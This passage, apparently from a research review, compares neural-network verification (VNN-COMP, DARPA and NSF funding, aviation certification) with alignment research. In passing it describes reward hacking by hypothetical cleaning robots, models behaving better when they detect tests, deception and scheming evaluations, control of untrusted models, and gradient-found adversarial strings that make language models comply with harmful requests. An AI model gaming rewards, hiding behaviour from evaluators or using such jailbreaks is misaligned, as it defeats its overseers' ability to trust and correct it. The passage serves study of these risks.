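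Benchmarks also wear out. On one that classifies malware, the deliberately basic SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 problems in 2026, so it no longer separates good tools from mediocre ones. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote a program called ReluSplitter that makes old problems harder without changing what the network computes. To see how this is possible, suppose a value z inside a network always lies between 0 and 2. A ReLU that receives z is always on, so a verifier never has to split it. But the same value can also be written as

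$$z = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-z),$$

and each of these ReLUs can be either on or off. SuperSimple settled 43% of the ReluSplitter problems, while alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all of them.

The competition also rewards work on local robustness. In 2026, seven of the 24 main benchmarks tested whether small changes to a picture could alter a classifier's answer. An eighth, SafeNLP, tested much the same for sentences. These eight benchmarks accounted for 59% of the problems in the main track but only a third of the possible score. Such problems are easy to produce because they don't need an expert to write them, as properties of a power grid or an aircraft do.

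Researchers already favoured local robustness before 2020, so the competition did not create this preference. The organisers have also included other properties. In 2026, the extended track had a benchmark about pairs of ACAS Xu networks, which only VNN-LIB 2.0 could express. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 50 of the benchmark's problems, but only three other tools scored on it.

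## Who paid for the research, and who has used it?

Running VNN-COMP costs much less than building the tools that compete in it. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that most of their rented machines cost about three dollars an hour. A benchmark could take up to six hours, so one run of one tool on all 14 benchmarks cost at most about $250. Developing a verifier takes years of salaried work, and government agencies, some of them military, have paid for much of it.

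### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in August 2017, six months after the Reluplex paper appeared. The program's manager, Sandeep Neema, wanted safety guarantees for military vehicles that contain learned components. DARPA (2017) explained that existing safety standards suited machines with a human operator and assumed that a system stops learning once it is in use. Testing alone was impractical. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for applicants, Neema (2017) cited a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing of self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

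DARPA describes the goal of *Assured Autonomy* as "continual assurance". Engineers give a provisional guarantee when they design a system, then monitor and update that guarantee while the system operates.

The guarantee is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to evidence. Suppose the claim is that a taxiing aircraft stays on the taxiway. The evidence might include a proof that the steering works as long as a neural network's estimate of the aircraft's position is off by less than half a metre. Tests may show that the network is this accurate, but only on camera images like those in its training data. Neema used the term "conditional" for evidence that depends on such an assumption. A monitor on the aircraft checks the assumption, and if something covers the camera, the evidence no longer supports the claim and the aircraft has to stop.

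Neema divided the work into four areas. Researchers in three would build design and verification tools, monitors, and assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate during operation. Contractors in the fourth would supply the vehicles and test problems, and couldn't also win contracts to develop the tools. The vehicles had to be unclassified, which made it easier for universities to take part.

The plan covered four years from May 2018, in three phases. Neema gave these targets as illustrations and asked applicants to propose their own.

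| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables in the verified system | Over 10, with no learned components | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components | None | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Share of computing used by monitors | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth as many | A hundredth | A thousandth |

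The target of 100 variables was very ambitious. Even the quadrotor in the 2026 ARCH competition has only 12 variables and one network. Neither the announcement nor the briefing gives the programme's budget.

### An aircraft, an army buggy and a submarine

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the tests at the end of the first phase. Boeing provided a small aircraft that used a camera to follow the centreline while taxiing. Teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the company SGT added their tools to it. When an obstacle appeared, the software detected it and steered around it. When the testers obscured the camera or added noise to its pictures, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Collins Aerospace, whose partners included Stanford, also showed its monitor intervening after the team deliberately put a fault in the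 learned component.

On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on the Polaris MRZR, an off-road buggy. Its network sorted the points measured by a laser scanner into "ground" and "not ground" so the vehicle could find obstacles. HRL first used its tools to look for situations where a learned component might fail, then ran simulations to confirm that these led to unsafe behaviour. HRL also had computer-checked proofs about a mathematical model of the component, and a monitor that measured how far the real vehicle departed from the model.

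Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an unmanned submarine that inspected structures on the seafloor without a map. With a learned component, the submarine needed only basic guidance and a single mission. Previously, an operator would have had to write detailed instructions and perhaps send it out several times.

These tests are better evidence for monitors than for proofs about neural networks. DARPA says the buggy's software performed significantly better than a baseline and the submarine saved a lot of time and energy, but it gives no figures for either and doesn't compare the results with Neema's targets. Neema said important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the real world.

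The programme produced tools that other people could use. Berkeley's VerifAI generates and analyses test situations for systems that contain learned components. Vanderbilt's ALC covers the whole process, from modelling a system and collecting data to training and verifying its networks. SRI, a research institute in California, developed TrinityAI, which SRI's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* page describes as addressing trust between people and machines, resistance to attacks, and interpretability. The programme also funded people who were already central to the field. Reluplex and Marabou came from Stanford, and Taylor Johnson, who helped found VNN-COMP, worked at Vanderbilt.

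Collins and Boeing later worked on collision avoidance. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional backup program each planned a way around another aircraft. A monitor predicted where each plan would lead and chose between them. The team also ran the demonstration with a deliberately defective network.

Marabou's analysis of the Boeing network confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But it also showed that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. This is one of the clearest cases of a verifier finding a fault in a network that a manufacturer had built, although the network was still a research prototype.

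### Other public money

The acknowledgements in the VNN-COMP reports list other funders. The table compares the acknowledgements by Müller and colleagues in 2022 with those by Ladner and colleagues in 2026.

| Source of money | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to the competition | Lu Jin Family Foundation | Safe Intelligence and MathWorks |
| DARPA | Assured Autonomy | Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning |
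| US Air Force research offices | Six contracts and awards | The same six |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Five grants | Five grants, two of them the same |
| German Research Foundation | – | One grant |

The companies that supported the 2026 competition paid for its computing. MathWorks has a commercial interest in the field because NNV and CORA both need its MATLAB software. The organisers wrote that renting machines for so many tools and benchmarks had become expensive, and they published their evaluation software so teams could test on their own servers.

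The change in DARPA funding is probably real, but the rest of the table is weaker evidence. The Air Force award numbers are identical in both years, and some appear to date from 2015, so the organisers may have copied the acknowledgements from one report to the next. The German grant appears after Tobias Ladner, from Munich, became an organiser. The acknowledgements mostly cover the organisers' own research, and other teams have their own funders.

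DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, or ANSR, aims to combine neural networks with explicit rules and logic. According to Cofer, the rationale is that current machine learning needs unsustainable amounts of data and often lacks the necessary assurance. One intended use is autonomous surveillance and reconnaissance. SRI alone received $5.4 million from the programme. According to the grants website Granted, DARPA invited proposals in 2026 for another programme, CLARA, which requires both mathematical rigour and methods that scale.

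NSF funds this research through its ordinary programmes on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software) and formal methods. Its grants are usually smaller than DARPA's. For example, SRI lists a $500,000 grant from the cyber-physical systems programme for work on systems that improve themselves. In Europe, funding has come from national research agencies and the European Union's Horizon Europe programme. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has tried to extend the approach to more general AI.

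### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 NSF started a programme with support from Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures foundation. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has also funded a great deal of alignment research, recommended a grant of $5 million and classified it under potential risks from advanced AI. The grant equals a quarter of the $20 million that NSF planned to spend over two years.

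NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, combines the concerns of both communities. The dangers it lists include wrong predictions and crashes, which any engineer would recognise, and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a worry from alignment research. It invites both mathematical proofs and methods for inspecting the internal logic of a trained model.

NSF accepted strong evidence from realistic but pessimistic test data in place of proofs, warning in its call that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs may be "difficult, if not impossible". It was stricter about the specification. Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, state which assumptions about the environment it depended on, and provide a way to measure how far the system met the specification. They could request up to $800,000, or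 up to $1.5 million if they ran experiments on a real learning system.

The call excluded work that improved safety only by making a system more accurate. It also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, including the kind of attacks that had made adversarial examples famous, but it still allowed work on robustness in general.

Pavithra Prabhakar, one of the NSF officials responsible for the programme, had entered a verifier in VNN-COMP the year before. Open Philanthropy's employees could not take part in any proposal.

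In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Eight concern robots, vehicles, power systems or controllers that learn by trial and error. Princeton is building a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary. The University of Virginia is generating rare but realistic traffic situations that might make self-driving software fail. The University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina are extending Simplex, the method that hands control to a trusted backup, so that it can adapt to unexpected changes.

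Only two projects are mainly about generative AI. Researchers at Harvard want mathematically rigorous checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois is working on ways to verify and enforce safety constraints on AI programs that generate sequences, such as text. Researchers from both universities have long been part of the alpha-beta-CROWN team. The remaining project, at the University of Wisconsin, is about detecting data unlike anything in the training set.

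Money from a funder concerned about advanced AI did reach verification and control researchers. Judging by NSF's summaries, it mostly paid them to continue in directions they had already chosen. The funders may have intended this, since the call's stated aim is to create a community that works on both design and rigorous reasoning.

The programme is no longer taking proposals. Its last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has archived the call and the programme page. Some of the research continues, though. GrantEngine, a website that copies details of public grants, lists an NSF award supported by the partnership as running until July 2027. The award's researchers plan to test their methods on small autonomous racing cars.

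### What the European regulator concluded

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides which aircraft and equipment may fly in Europe. In April 2023 it published a report with Collins Aerospace on whether formal methods could help it approve neural networks. EASA's summary of the report, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can provide evidence for several of the agency's certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle large models. The report doesn't recommend a particular tool.

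The usual way of checking aircraft software doesn't work for neural networks. The standard rules for critical software require engineers to show that their tests exercise every part of the code and that each part serves some requirement. A neural network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications, so a few tests can run every line and show almost nothing about how the network behaves. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight back to a requirement.

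EASA and Collins therefore looked at properties of the network's behaviour, such as stability, which means that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output. This is close to what machine learning researchers call local robustness. Aviation engineers use "robustness" to mean good behaviour near the edge of the system's design conditions, such as the highest permitted temperature.

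In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) applied formal methods to a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Their checks included monotonicity, which for a bearing could mean that the predicted remaining life must not increase when the measured damage increases. Such a requirement is easy to write down, unlike "recognise a pedestrian".

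The network is a realistic industrial example with fairly low stakes, because maintenance staff use its output on the ground and a mistake doesn't immediately endanger a flight. VNN-COMP still uses a benchmark based on it, and in 2026 seven tools settled all 62 problems.

EASA used the results in MLEAP, a larger project it launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect and two French partners, using Horizon Europe money. EASA says the project examined speech recognition for air traffic control, the use of cameras to find damage, and ACAS Xu, and that its findings will support new rules and work on an industry standard.

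### A standard that is almost finished

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to guide manufacturers in developing machine learning for aircraft and air traffic control. In August 2025, the committee's members still had about 1,800 comments from a first ballot to address and expected to publish the standard in June 2026. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

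The committee's secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, published a method in 2001 for verifying neural networks in fuel gauges. Twenty-five years later, the industry still has no finished standard for approving such networks.

SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, limits the first edition to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. This excludes the kind of learning in flight that NASA tried on its F-15, as well as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Boeing's collision-avoidance network was trained by reinforcement learning, so the first edition wouldn't cover it even if Marabou had found no fault.

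Manufacturers also can't use the draft for the most critical functions. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety, and the draft excludes levels A and B. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques in a later edition.

Cofer suggested two possible routes to the first approvals. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, engineers might treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For more critical uses, they could start with small networks that have only a few numerical inputs, such as those for a fuel gauge or ACAS Xu, but would need to show that the network does nothing unintended. Cofer allows them to show this with formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing, so a manufacturer might certify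 a simple network without a verifier.

Machine learning helps most with interpreting camera images, but Cofer calls the networks that do this the hardest to verify. Small networks are easier to verify and approve, but manufacturers tend to need them less, because engineers often have a conventional alternative and use the network only to save memory or computing time.

### Has any approved product relied on a proof?

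As of December 2026, no regulator or manufacturer appears to have announced an approved product whose safety case relied on a proof from a neural network verifier. A company might have used such a proof privately, or as additional evidence. But aviation companies have good reason to publicise a first approval, so there probably hasn't been one.

The best-known examples are all research rather than products. The ACAS Xu networks are an early prototype, and Bak and Tran found collisions when they analysed them in a closed loop. Boeing's network flew only in a demonstration, with a monitor and a backup. Collins's bearing network was an industrial case study. Industry does take an interest in verification. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) note that certification bodies now advocate formal methods as a way to show compliance, so a proof could help a manufacturer.

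It is also unclear how much evidence a regulator would want. NASA (2024) identified evidence that would be necessary for learned components in aircraft, but did not settle how much would be sufficient.

Some researchers think proofs are the wrong goal for certification. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to set an acceptable probability of failure and developers to estimate a network's actual probability from random samples, which requires no access to its weights. Alpha-beta-CROWN has proved local properties of a network with 138 million parameters, so their objection that exact verification is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons is too pessimistic for some properties. But they are right that a proof needs the weights, which many companies won't share.

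Sampling is difficult too, because critical aircraft functions are allowed to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a billion causes a failure, engineers would need about three billion random tests without a failure. Levy and Perl's method needs far fewer because it assumes that certain scores from the network follow a bell curve, and uses that curve to estimate how often rare failures happen. On small ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the curve is still accurate for one-in-a-billion events. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption sometimes fails, as it does for language models that read text with typing errors.

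### How vehicles and aircraft shaped the questions

Verification researchers can state problems about vehicles and aircraft precisely, because engineers already have equations for how these machines move and almost everyone agrees that they shouldn't crash. DARPA's interest in such machines encouraged researchers to analyse whole systems over time and to build monitors for the parts they couldn't verify. The programme probably also helped spread the term "learning-enabled component", which NASA and NSF later used in similar forms.

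But researchers were interested in physical machines long before Assured Autonomy, so funders didn't create that interest. More likely, agencies and researchers chose each other because they already cared about the same machines.

Funders' influence on the research had limits. DARPA asked for safe vehicles, and NSF's 2023 call required safety properties for whole systems, yet a large share of VNN-COMP problems still concern local robustness, which is whether a network's output stays the same when an image changes slightly. Such problems are easy to produce, which seems to have mattered at least as much as what the agencies wanted.

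Neither influence gave researchers much reason to study AI systems that talk to people. In Neema's example from 2017, an unmanned ship had to avoid collisions and follow another vessel. The rules of navigation already defined much of what counted as safe, but there are no equivalent rules for conversation.

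## How does this research differ from machine learning alignment?

Alignment researchers mostly study systems for which nobody has written such rules. Today these are mainly large language models, which learn to produce text and increasingly carry out tasks on computers. Alignment and verification researchers worry about different failures, so they study different systems and rely on different evidence.

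### A faulty part or a wrong aim

Verification researchers usually worry that part of a machine will fail at a task everyone understands. For example, a collision-avoidance network might output an instruction to stay on course when the aircraft should turn. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of verification methods for machine learning, uses a common engineering definition of safety, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to people's health.

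Alignment researchers worry more that a capable system will pursue the wrong aim. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. It could earn the reward by disabling its own vision, or by covering a mess with something it can't see through. No part has failed, and a more capable robot would be better at finding such tricks. The paper defines an accident as any case in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system did something harmful and unexpected. This definition includes a chatbot that deceives people without injuring anyone, which the engineering definition leaves out.

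### "Clear of conflict" and "be honest"

Property 3 in the Reluplex paper is a typical specification for a known task. It forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Every condition is a limit on a number, so a verifier can check the whole region they define. Engineers can still write the wrong property, as they did with property 2, but they could recognise that mistake because they know what acceptable advice looks like.

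A company that wants to prove its chatbot is honest can allow any conversation as the precondition, but the postcondition is hard to write. If it requires every answer to be true, the verifier needs a list of all true answers, and an honest mistake counts as a lie. If it requires every answer to match what the model believes, someone has to find those beliefs among billions of weights. Alignment researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated it very important but hard to make progress on with a modest budget.

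The company could instead require that human judges rate the answers as honest. This requirement is measurable, but training a model to meet it rewards whatever convinces the judges, much as the cleaning robot's reward encourages it to hide the mess.

Local robustness doesn't help either. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines it relative to a correct label that someone has already supplied, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no such label. One could drop the label and require only that the model give the same answer when the question is slightly reworded, but a model that lies consistently would meet that requirement.

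Verification researchers usually start from a specification, while alignment researchers often have to look for one. Some alignment researchers have tried exact definitions. For example, to stop a robot from disturbing its surroundings, Amodei and colleagues first consider penalising any difference between the current state of the room and its original state. But the robot would then have a reason to stop people from moving anything.

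Another idea is to penalise "empowerment", a measure, in bits, of how precisely an agent's actions determine what happens next. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because it can only be pressed or not pressed. Both definitions are mathematically precise, but proving that a robot satisfied either one would prove the wrong property.

### Robots and language models

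*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports on a 2024 workshop of 30 researchers, mostly from formal methods and robotics. Its 11 case studies include a spacecraft that grasps debris, a drone that inspects mines, a robot that helps around the house, and the underwater vehicle from DARPA's programme. Most are physical machines, although one is a system that helps hospital staff assess emergency patients.

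O'Brien and colleagues asked experts mainly about language models. Four of the 105 research areas on their list, including robotics and attacks on machine vision, concerned other systems. They left these four out of the results because too few experts rated them.

The networks also differ in size. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in VNN-COMP. They are transformers, which are still hard to verify even at a tiny fraction of that size.

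### Proofs and experiments

Alignment researchers mostly rely on experiments instead of proofs. They might put a model in a situation where lying would help it finish a task, and count how often it lies. If it never lies in 1,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that it lies less than about 0.3% of the time in situations like these. This bound doesn't apply if a user searches for the rare conversation in which the model lies.

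A capable model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual. The experts in O'Brien's survey ranked tests for deception, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) third among all areas. A proof would avoid this problem because it would cover both tests and real use. Proofs about honesty would therefore help alignment researchers a great deal, but they have no specification of honesty to prove. In an experiment, a person can judge each answer without one.

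### Conferences, forums and funders

Verification researchers publish at conferences such as CAV, HSCC and SAIV. Alignment researchers publish at machine learning conferences and in preprints, company reports and online forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) calls two of these forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, central platforms for some AI safety communities. A verification researcher who reads only conference proceedings will miss much of what alignment researchers write.

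Distance between fields isn't unusual, though. The 2024 workshop brought together two series on reliable autonomous systems. One series lacked the industrial examples of the other, whose participants tended not to know the latest formal methods.

Verification research has depended heavily on government money, while AI companies and philanthropists pay for much of alignment research. Four of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and another, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. But the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program combined government and philanthropic money.

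### Contacts since 2015

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, covers the concerns of both fields. It grew out of a conference that year, and over 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. It names four areas of research on robust AI: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security (preventing others from manipulating the system) and control (making sure people can still correct the system once it is running). Control engineers use "control" to mean steering a machine by feedback, whereas alignment researchers use it to mean keeping people in charge of an AI system or limiting the harm it can do.

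Russell and colleagues illustrate the difference between verification and validity with a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can score highly by dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. Suppose a room contains one kilogram of dirt, and the specification requires the robot to pick up five kilograms. A robot that picks up the same kilogram five times satisfies the specification, and a sound verifier could prove that it does. Russell and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

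Their article also cites Pulina and Tacchella's verifier and research on adaptive control and hybrid systems, so people worried about advanced AI knew of this work before the field grew. They also raise a long-term problem that aircraft engineers don't face. A program that rewrites itself might first try to prove that its next version is safe. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove that an equally powerful successor reasons reliably.

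*Concrete Problems* followed in 2016. Three of its five problems come from objectives that are wrong or impractical to evaluate often: side effects, reward hacking, and supervising a system when people can check only some of its work. The other two are familiar to control engineers. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without causing a disaster, and robustness to distributional shift means coping with situations unlike the training data.

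For safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues suggest letting a learning system try any action from which a trusted controller could still recover. For example, a helicopter may dive as long as the controller can pull out in time. This is essentially the rule behind Simplex. They also cite reachability analysis and H-infinity control, a branch of control theory in which engineers design for the worst disturbance. Distributional shift was later a concern in DARPA's programme too.

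Amodei and colleagues admired the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but thought such verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning. About eight months later, Katz and colleagues published proofs about neural networks for a system of the same kind. The proofs showed that verification is feasible for some neural networks, which Amodei and colleagues hadn't denied, but those networks were very small.

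Borg and colleagues tried to sort the papers in their review by the five problems, but the scheme didn't cover what verification researchers were working on, so they made seven categories of their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases and finds gaps in the original framing.

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped to give the fields a shared vocabulary by dividing AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Formal verification starts from a given specification, but DeepMind used "specification" to mean the problem of making a system's objective match what its designers want. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later organised its introduction to AI safety around the same three terms.

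DeepMind researchers also worked on proofs, and developed the 2018 interval method for certified training. In March 2019 Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues there described three ways to make a network meet a specification: search for violations, train the network to avoid them, and prove that none remain. *CAMUS* (2019) observes that the search for provable robustness was bringing machine learning and formal methods researchers together, but that most of the work concerned adversarial examples. This shared work was therefore narrow, and did not address what a system should aim for.

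### Researchers who crossed over

Zico Kolter first worked on verification, training provably robust networks with Eric Wong and helping to write the beta-CROWN paper. In 2023 Andy Zou, Kolter and colleagues showed that adding an odd-looking string of characters to a harmful request could make language models comply when they would normally refuse. They found such strings by using the model's gradients, much as earlier attackers had found harmful changes to pixels. This work extended the study of attacks to language models, but it didn't include proofs of robustness like those in Kolter's earlier research. In 2024 Kolter joined OpenAI's board and became chair of its safety and security committee.

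Jacob Steinhardt, who helped write the alignment paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, later worked with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang on one of the first methods for training a neural network together with a proof of its robustness.

Sanjit Seshia, whose 2016 agenda for verified AI came from formal methods, also studied how to learn what people want. In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan, Shankar Sastry and Seshia showed people pairs of possible car movements, asked which they preferred, and inferred a reward function from the answers. Developers of language models later used similar comparisons to train chatbots. Dragan went on to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In 2024 Seshia joined Russell and Tegmark in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposed extending proofs to more general systems.

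### How much do the fields cite each other?

No published study appears to have counted citations between verification and alignment research. The closest is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which used a map of scientific papers grouped into clusters by their citation links. Toner and Acharya searched the map for terms such as "adversarial example" and "reward learning", then read titles and abstracts to remove irrelevant clusters. This left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

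One cluster of 781 papers deals mainly with testing and verifying machine learning systems. Research on learning rewards from people falls into three other clusters, which total 4,039 papers. *Concrete Problems* is in another cluster, which has 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI. Toner and Acharya found that cluster by accident and didn't count it among the eight clusters.

This suggests that each group cites its own literature more than the others', but Toner and Acharya don't report how many citations cross between clusters. They didn't use "verification" as a search term, so they may have missed some of the verification literature. Most of the reward-learning papers are about robots, and the data predate ChatGPT.

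In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. They didn't include CAV, HSCC or any other conference on formal methods or control. This omission is mild evidence that those fields are separate from AI safety research.

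Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh analysed which words appear together in the titles and abstracts of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. One of the four clusters they found concerns the safe control of learning systems. They say this cluster directly mirrors control theory, and they see AI safety as a natural extension of older safety engineering. Noisy or unusual data was the most common of the eight types of risk they identified. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether a system will let people correct it.

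Their method favours this conclusion, though. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" also matches a lot of work in ordinary statistics. They also left out the forums where many alignment researchers write. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also objects that treating AI safety as a branch of engineering excludes projects that try to prevent harm by other means.

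A survey by O'Brien and colleagues shows how highly AI safety experts value verification methods. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 rated the research areas they knew about for importance and tractability, each on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and tractable if $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. They ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings.

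| Research area | Rank out of 76 | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and related abilities | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
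| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Control theory applications in AI safety | 72 | 3.09 | 2.60 |

Only 4 to 12 people rated each of these areas, so the exact ranks mean little. But the experts had more doubts about how much a modest sum would achieve in formal verification than about the field's importance.

The third row, which alignment researchers call "AI control", is close to run-time assurance. The experts ranked AI control far above control theory, perhaps because they associate control theory with machines. Run-time assurance is harder to apply to language models than to aircraft, because NASA's engineers could state the F-15's limits as numbers, while nobody has a complete list of the harmful things an AI agent could do on a computer.

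### Do the proofs matter for advanced AI?

Critics of verification object that it proves properties that matter little for advanced AI, since a model can be locally robust and still pursue the wrong aim. Some verification researchers doubt that local robustness is a good specification even for image classifiers. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reports that, for a standard set of handwritten digits, regions around the training images contained none of the test images, so proofs about those regions did not cover new handwriting.

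The paper proposes using patterns inside the network instead. If nearly all pictures of a 7 turn the same neurons on and off, a verifier can try to prove that every input with that pattern gets the label 7. Patterns like this covered up to 84% of the test images. This is an improvement, but the pattern comes from the network itself, so the proof can't show that every input with the pattern looks like a 7.

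*The Alignment Trap* (2025) raises a second objection, that methods like Reluplex face fundamental limits as systems become more capable. The NP-completeness result supports some pessimism, but it concerns the worst case, and verifiers have become far faster since Reluplex. The lack of a specification is a more serious obstacle, because a faster verifier wouldn't remove it.

Verification researchers can reply that they never meant to prove everything. Because certification takes so much computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for safety-critical or security-critical uses. Some researchers worried about human extinction want proofs too. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists formal verification as a research direction, arguing that nobody would launch a rocket after merely testing its components. It adds that other research would have to help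 define safety for society as a whole before anyone could verify it.

### Does alignment research make precise enough claims?

Alignment researchers face the opposite criticism, that they make vague claims and offer no guarantees. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write that provable guarantees are essential if people are to trust AI with high-stakes decisions, a standard that no experiment on a language model can meet on its own.

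*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls for a standard of evidence lower than proof. It compares alignment research with safety engineering and reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. No independent researchers had confirmed the results of any of them. None of the papers on interpretability or on training from human feedback tested the worst case. The papers often described their limitations in words but rarely included structured measurements of uncertainty.

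The study is very small, with ten papers and a single reader. It found no cases, which by its own calculation is compatible with a true rate of up to 27.8%. Even at that rate, most alignment papers would lack a check that engineers expect. Alignment researchers could add such checks without waiting for better theory, because repeating an experiment or searching for bad cases doesn't require a formal specification.

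The demand for exact definitions is harder to meet. Amodei and colleagues say they aim partly to define side effects and reward hacking more clearly. Their power switch example shows what can go wrong if researchers settle on a formula too early. This is a good defence of inexact definitions in early work on a new problem, but a weaker one for a company that says a finished product is safe. A company that can't define honesty can still report which situations it tested, how often the model lied, and what it didn't test.

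### Different subjects and real disagreements

Much of the argument between the two fields arises because they study different systems. A proof about a neural network in an aircraft is useful even if nobody ever proves anything about a chatbot. Verification researchers can defend such a proof without claiming that it solves alignment, and alignment researchers don't need to object to it. The fields also agree more than their criticisms suggest, since both see specifying what a system should do as a central difficulty.

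Researchers disagree about how far proofs can go. In O'Brien's survey, verifiable and robust architectures divided the experts more than any other area. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a five-point scale, so some experts must have rated the area very high and others very low. More theorems about small networks won't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether anyone can state and prove a useful property of a much more general system.

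The two fields also disagree about what to do without a proof of safety. Aviation engineers can leave out a component if they can't show that it is safe, and the industry's draft standard excludes machine learning from the most critical functions. Alignment researchers generally expect companies to release more capable models whether or not anybody can guarantee their safety. If they are right, partial evidence before a release is more useful than a proof years later. Leaving out whatever can't be shown to be safe would be much more attractive if regulators could make companies wait.

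## Can safety proofs be extended to general-purpose AI?

In May 2024, 17 researchers proposed extending safety proofs from aircraft and cars to AI systems in general. The group included verification researchers, such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett, and people who had warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, thanks the UK AI Safety Institute for hosting the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where four of the researchers learned how similar their plans were.

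The researchers argue that tests alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe. ChatGPT's developers had tested it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. For sufficiently risky systems, they want developers to provide a quantitative safety guarantee.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

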